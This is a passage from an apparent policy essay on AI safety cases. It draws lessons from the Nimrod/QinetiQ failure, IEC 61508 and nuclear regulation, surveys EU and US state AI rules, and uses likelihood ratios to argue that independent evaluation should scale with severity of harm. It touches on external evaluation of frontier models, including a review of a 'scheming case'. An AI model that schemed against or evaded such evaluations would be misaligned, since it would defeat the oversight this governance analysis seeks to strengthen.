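An adviser who signs without reading is as likely to sign a bad case as a good one, so the signature has a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose an official was 80% confident in the safety case and gave QinetiQ's approval the same weight as a pass in the base example. The official's confidence would have risen to 93% when it should have stayed at 80%. QinetiQ was a separate company from both BAE and the ministry, so on organisational independence alone it would have met the highest level in IEC 61508. That independence did not make its approval useful as evidence, because QinetiQ did not do the work.

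QinetiQ later commissioned an independent review of its failings and, according to GovConWire (2010), created the post of group safety director on its recommendation.

Independence is one of the four principles in Haddon-Cave's report, so he did not reject outside advice. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he put more of the blame on people's assumptions that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that they could relax once they had outsourced the safety case to its manufacturer. He advised organisations that outsource work not to outsource their thinking. For an AI developer, this means that someone inside the company has to read an outside report closely enough to challenge it, even if it is favourable.

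### What AI rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to treating outside evaluation as evidence. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. For models that pose the most serious risks, signatories undertake to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff. The Code makes two exceptions:

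- The company can show that the model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.
- The company looked for qualified evaluators early enough and couldn't find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is reasonable because it stops a company from treating a missing test as a pass. The first is more doubtful because a company needs good evidence that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one to use it, and an outside test is one of the main ways to get that evidence.

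American states have mostly relied on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which is a company-wide plan for assessing and reducing the risks of their models. When they release a new model, they must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators helped assess it, but the law does not require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

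Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and will be a check on the company. Because they are annual, a developer could release several models between audits.

### What a framework audit can show

How much such an audit reveals about a model depends on what the auditor must determine. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own safety framework learns a lot about the company but little about the model. Suppose the framework of the developer in the invented case has one rule, which is to run the 40 puzzles before every release and release no model that solves 12 or more. The auditor inspects the records and confirms that staff ran the puzzles, the model solved 5, and the developer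 followed the rule. The developer would pass this audit even if the puzzles were a poor proxy for X, or if customers had better tools than the testers.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of developers whose model can't do X would pass this audit, and so would 90% of those whose model can. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and raises confidence that the model can't do X from 80% to 81%. Failing has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.10, or 0.5, and lowers that confidence from 80% to 67%.

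Buhl and colleagues make the same distinction. They say a safety case must show that the developer kept to its framework and also justify that framework, by explaining why a model below the framework's thresholds is safe enough to deploy. Haddon-Cave likewise lists audits that look only at process among the failings of safety cases.

Assessors under IEC 61508 also check compliance, but with a standard the developer didn't write, and they have to judge the safety achieved as well. An AI audit would be much more informative if the auditor could also criticise the framework's thresholds and tests. Even without that power, an audit can show that a company keeps its promises and doesn't skip its own tests. In ONR's scheme, this would support the first leg, evidence of good production.

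### The leg that AI safety cases lack

AI safety cases are weakest on that first leg. In their March 2026 comparison with established practice, Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should begin with development and continue until the system goes out of service. Most of the AI work they examined relies instead on tests of the finished model, which they believe no other safety-critical industry would accept as sufficient.

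Feakins and colleagues give possible examples of earlier evidence. A developer might change its training to limit what the model knows about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and record why it expected this to work. Before building a more powerful kind of model whose reasoning is harder to read, managers might weigh that risk and document their decision. Feakins and colleagues also dispute a suggestion in previous work that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They think the need for a safe organisation grows with a model's abilities.

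If a safety case lacks evidence about how the developer made its training decisions, outside tests of the finished model have to make up for the gap. Outside reviewers could also help by examining those decisions, but they would need access to records and staff during development.

But the first leg is harder to build for AI than for ordinary software. Lundteigen explains that an AI system's specification is only implicit in its training data, and that nobody can review its workings line by line as they can with conventional code. Even good production evidence for a frontier model will therefore probably remain weaker than for a reactor's shutdown software. It is still worth having, because a record of what the developer trained the model to do can reveal problems that tests on the finished model would miss.

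Established practice isn't always good either. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believes. Haddon-Cave used the same phrase about the Nimrod. He proposed replacing safety cases with shorter "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues say the Ministry of Defence later reviewed and rejected the idea. However, BAE began the Nimrod's safety case after the aircraft had been flying for over 30 years, so its failure is a poor argument against safety cases that start with the design.

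### Why independence should rise with severity

A simple calculation shows why a more dangerous release needs more independent evidence. Let B be the benefit of releasing the model if the safety claim is true, and L the loss if it is false. Releasing is worthwhile only if

odds that the claim is true > L / B.

The developer in the base example starts with odds of 4 to 1, so the outside evidence must have a likelihood ratio of at least L / (4B). As shown earlier, if a single fault would make every outside test pass a fraction u of dangerous models, the combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 / u. The outside evidence can therefore be sufficient only if u is at most 4B / L.

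| Loss compared with benefit | Likelihood ratio that the outside evidence needs | Largest tolerable chance that one fault fools every outside test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 | 40% |
| 100 times | 25 | 4% |
| 1,000 times | 250 | 0.4% |

A single pass in the base example, with a ratio of 3.17, is enough for the first row. The last row would need five passes from fully independent tests. If the tests share prompts that would fail to draw out the ability in even 1% of dangerous models, no number of passes is enough for that row. The more severe the harm, the smaller the shared fault that more testing can't make up for.

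Few people could honestly claim that the chance of a shared fault is below 0.4%, so a release this dangerous shouldn't depend on outside tests alone. Good evidence about how the developer built the model might raise the starting odds from 4 to 1 to 100 to 1. The outside evidence would then need a ratio of only 10, and the chance of a shared fault could be as high as 10%. The developer could also reduce the possible loss with a limited release. When the alternative is a short delay for better tests, B is only the benefit of releasing a few weeks sooner, which raises the required odds.

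A developer that estimated L and B itself would be tempted to choose convenient values. IEC 61508 partly avoids this by using broad categories of harm. A regulator could do the same for AI, for example by requiring evaluation by an independent organisation wherever a failure could kill many people. The Frontier Model Forum already describes a loose version of this among its members, in which targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, while a model near or past it may also need outsiders to apply their own methods. The Forum leaves the choice to the developer, and a regulator would mainly have to change that.

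### Practical objections

Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model well. If every model needed several outside evaluations, demand would exceed supply, and some evaluators might sign off without looking closely, as QinetiQ did. This is a reason not to require the same independence for every claim. A scale based on severity would reserve the best evaluators for the claims where a mistake would do the most harm, and let a separate internal team check the rest. IEC 61508 also requires assessors to be competent, so a developer couldn't meet the standard by hiring whoever was available.

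Release schedules are a more serious problem. A conventional functional safety assessment takes days, whereas the review of DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months, and METR spent eleven weeks investigating AI research at Anthropic. Some developers would have replaced the model by then. But much of the work doesn't require the finished model. ONR expects operators to plan the independent checks at the start of a project, and IEC 61508 spreads assessment over the system's whole life. Outsiders could examine the invented case's puzzles, prompts and list of threats months before the model is ready, and only the final tests would have to wait. If there isn't time for those, the developer can delay the release or restrict it.

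Security sometimes justifies limiting what evaluators take away, but seldom justifies excluding them. Parkes describes a similar problem in nuclear power, where much of the evidence about components an operator buys is commercially secret. ONR still expects the operator's assessors to see it, often under a non-disclosure agreement. AI evaluators can also work on the developer's premises, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. Each additional evaluator increases the risk of a leak, so a second one should be able to find faults the first would miss. For some dangers, security is a reason to bring in outsiders. The Forum points out that government bodies can supply data or expertise that developers may lack for tests in classified areas.

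The lack of settled methods is the hardest objection to answer. The Forum acknowledges that there are no technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities, so results from different evaluators are difficult to compare. Greater independence protects against bias and some shared mistakes, but two independent teams can both use a test that doesn't work. ONR requires especially thorough evidence that a new technique works before anyone relies on it. AI evaluators could provide some of this evidence by trying their tests on models known to have the dangerous ability being tested for.

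Until a test has been shown to work, the decision-maker should limit the claims it can be used to support. The developer in the invented case could then claim that its model solved 5 of the 40 puzzles under stated conditions, but not that the public can't do X with it. European nuclear regulators apply a similar principle to computer-based protection systems. If an operator can't demonstrate with high confidence that such a system will work, the operator must also provide a different means of protection. For an AI developer, the additional protection could be offering the model only to vetted customers or withholding the tools that would make X possible.
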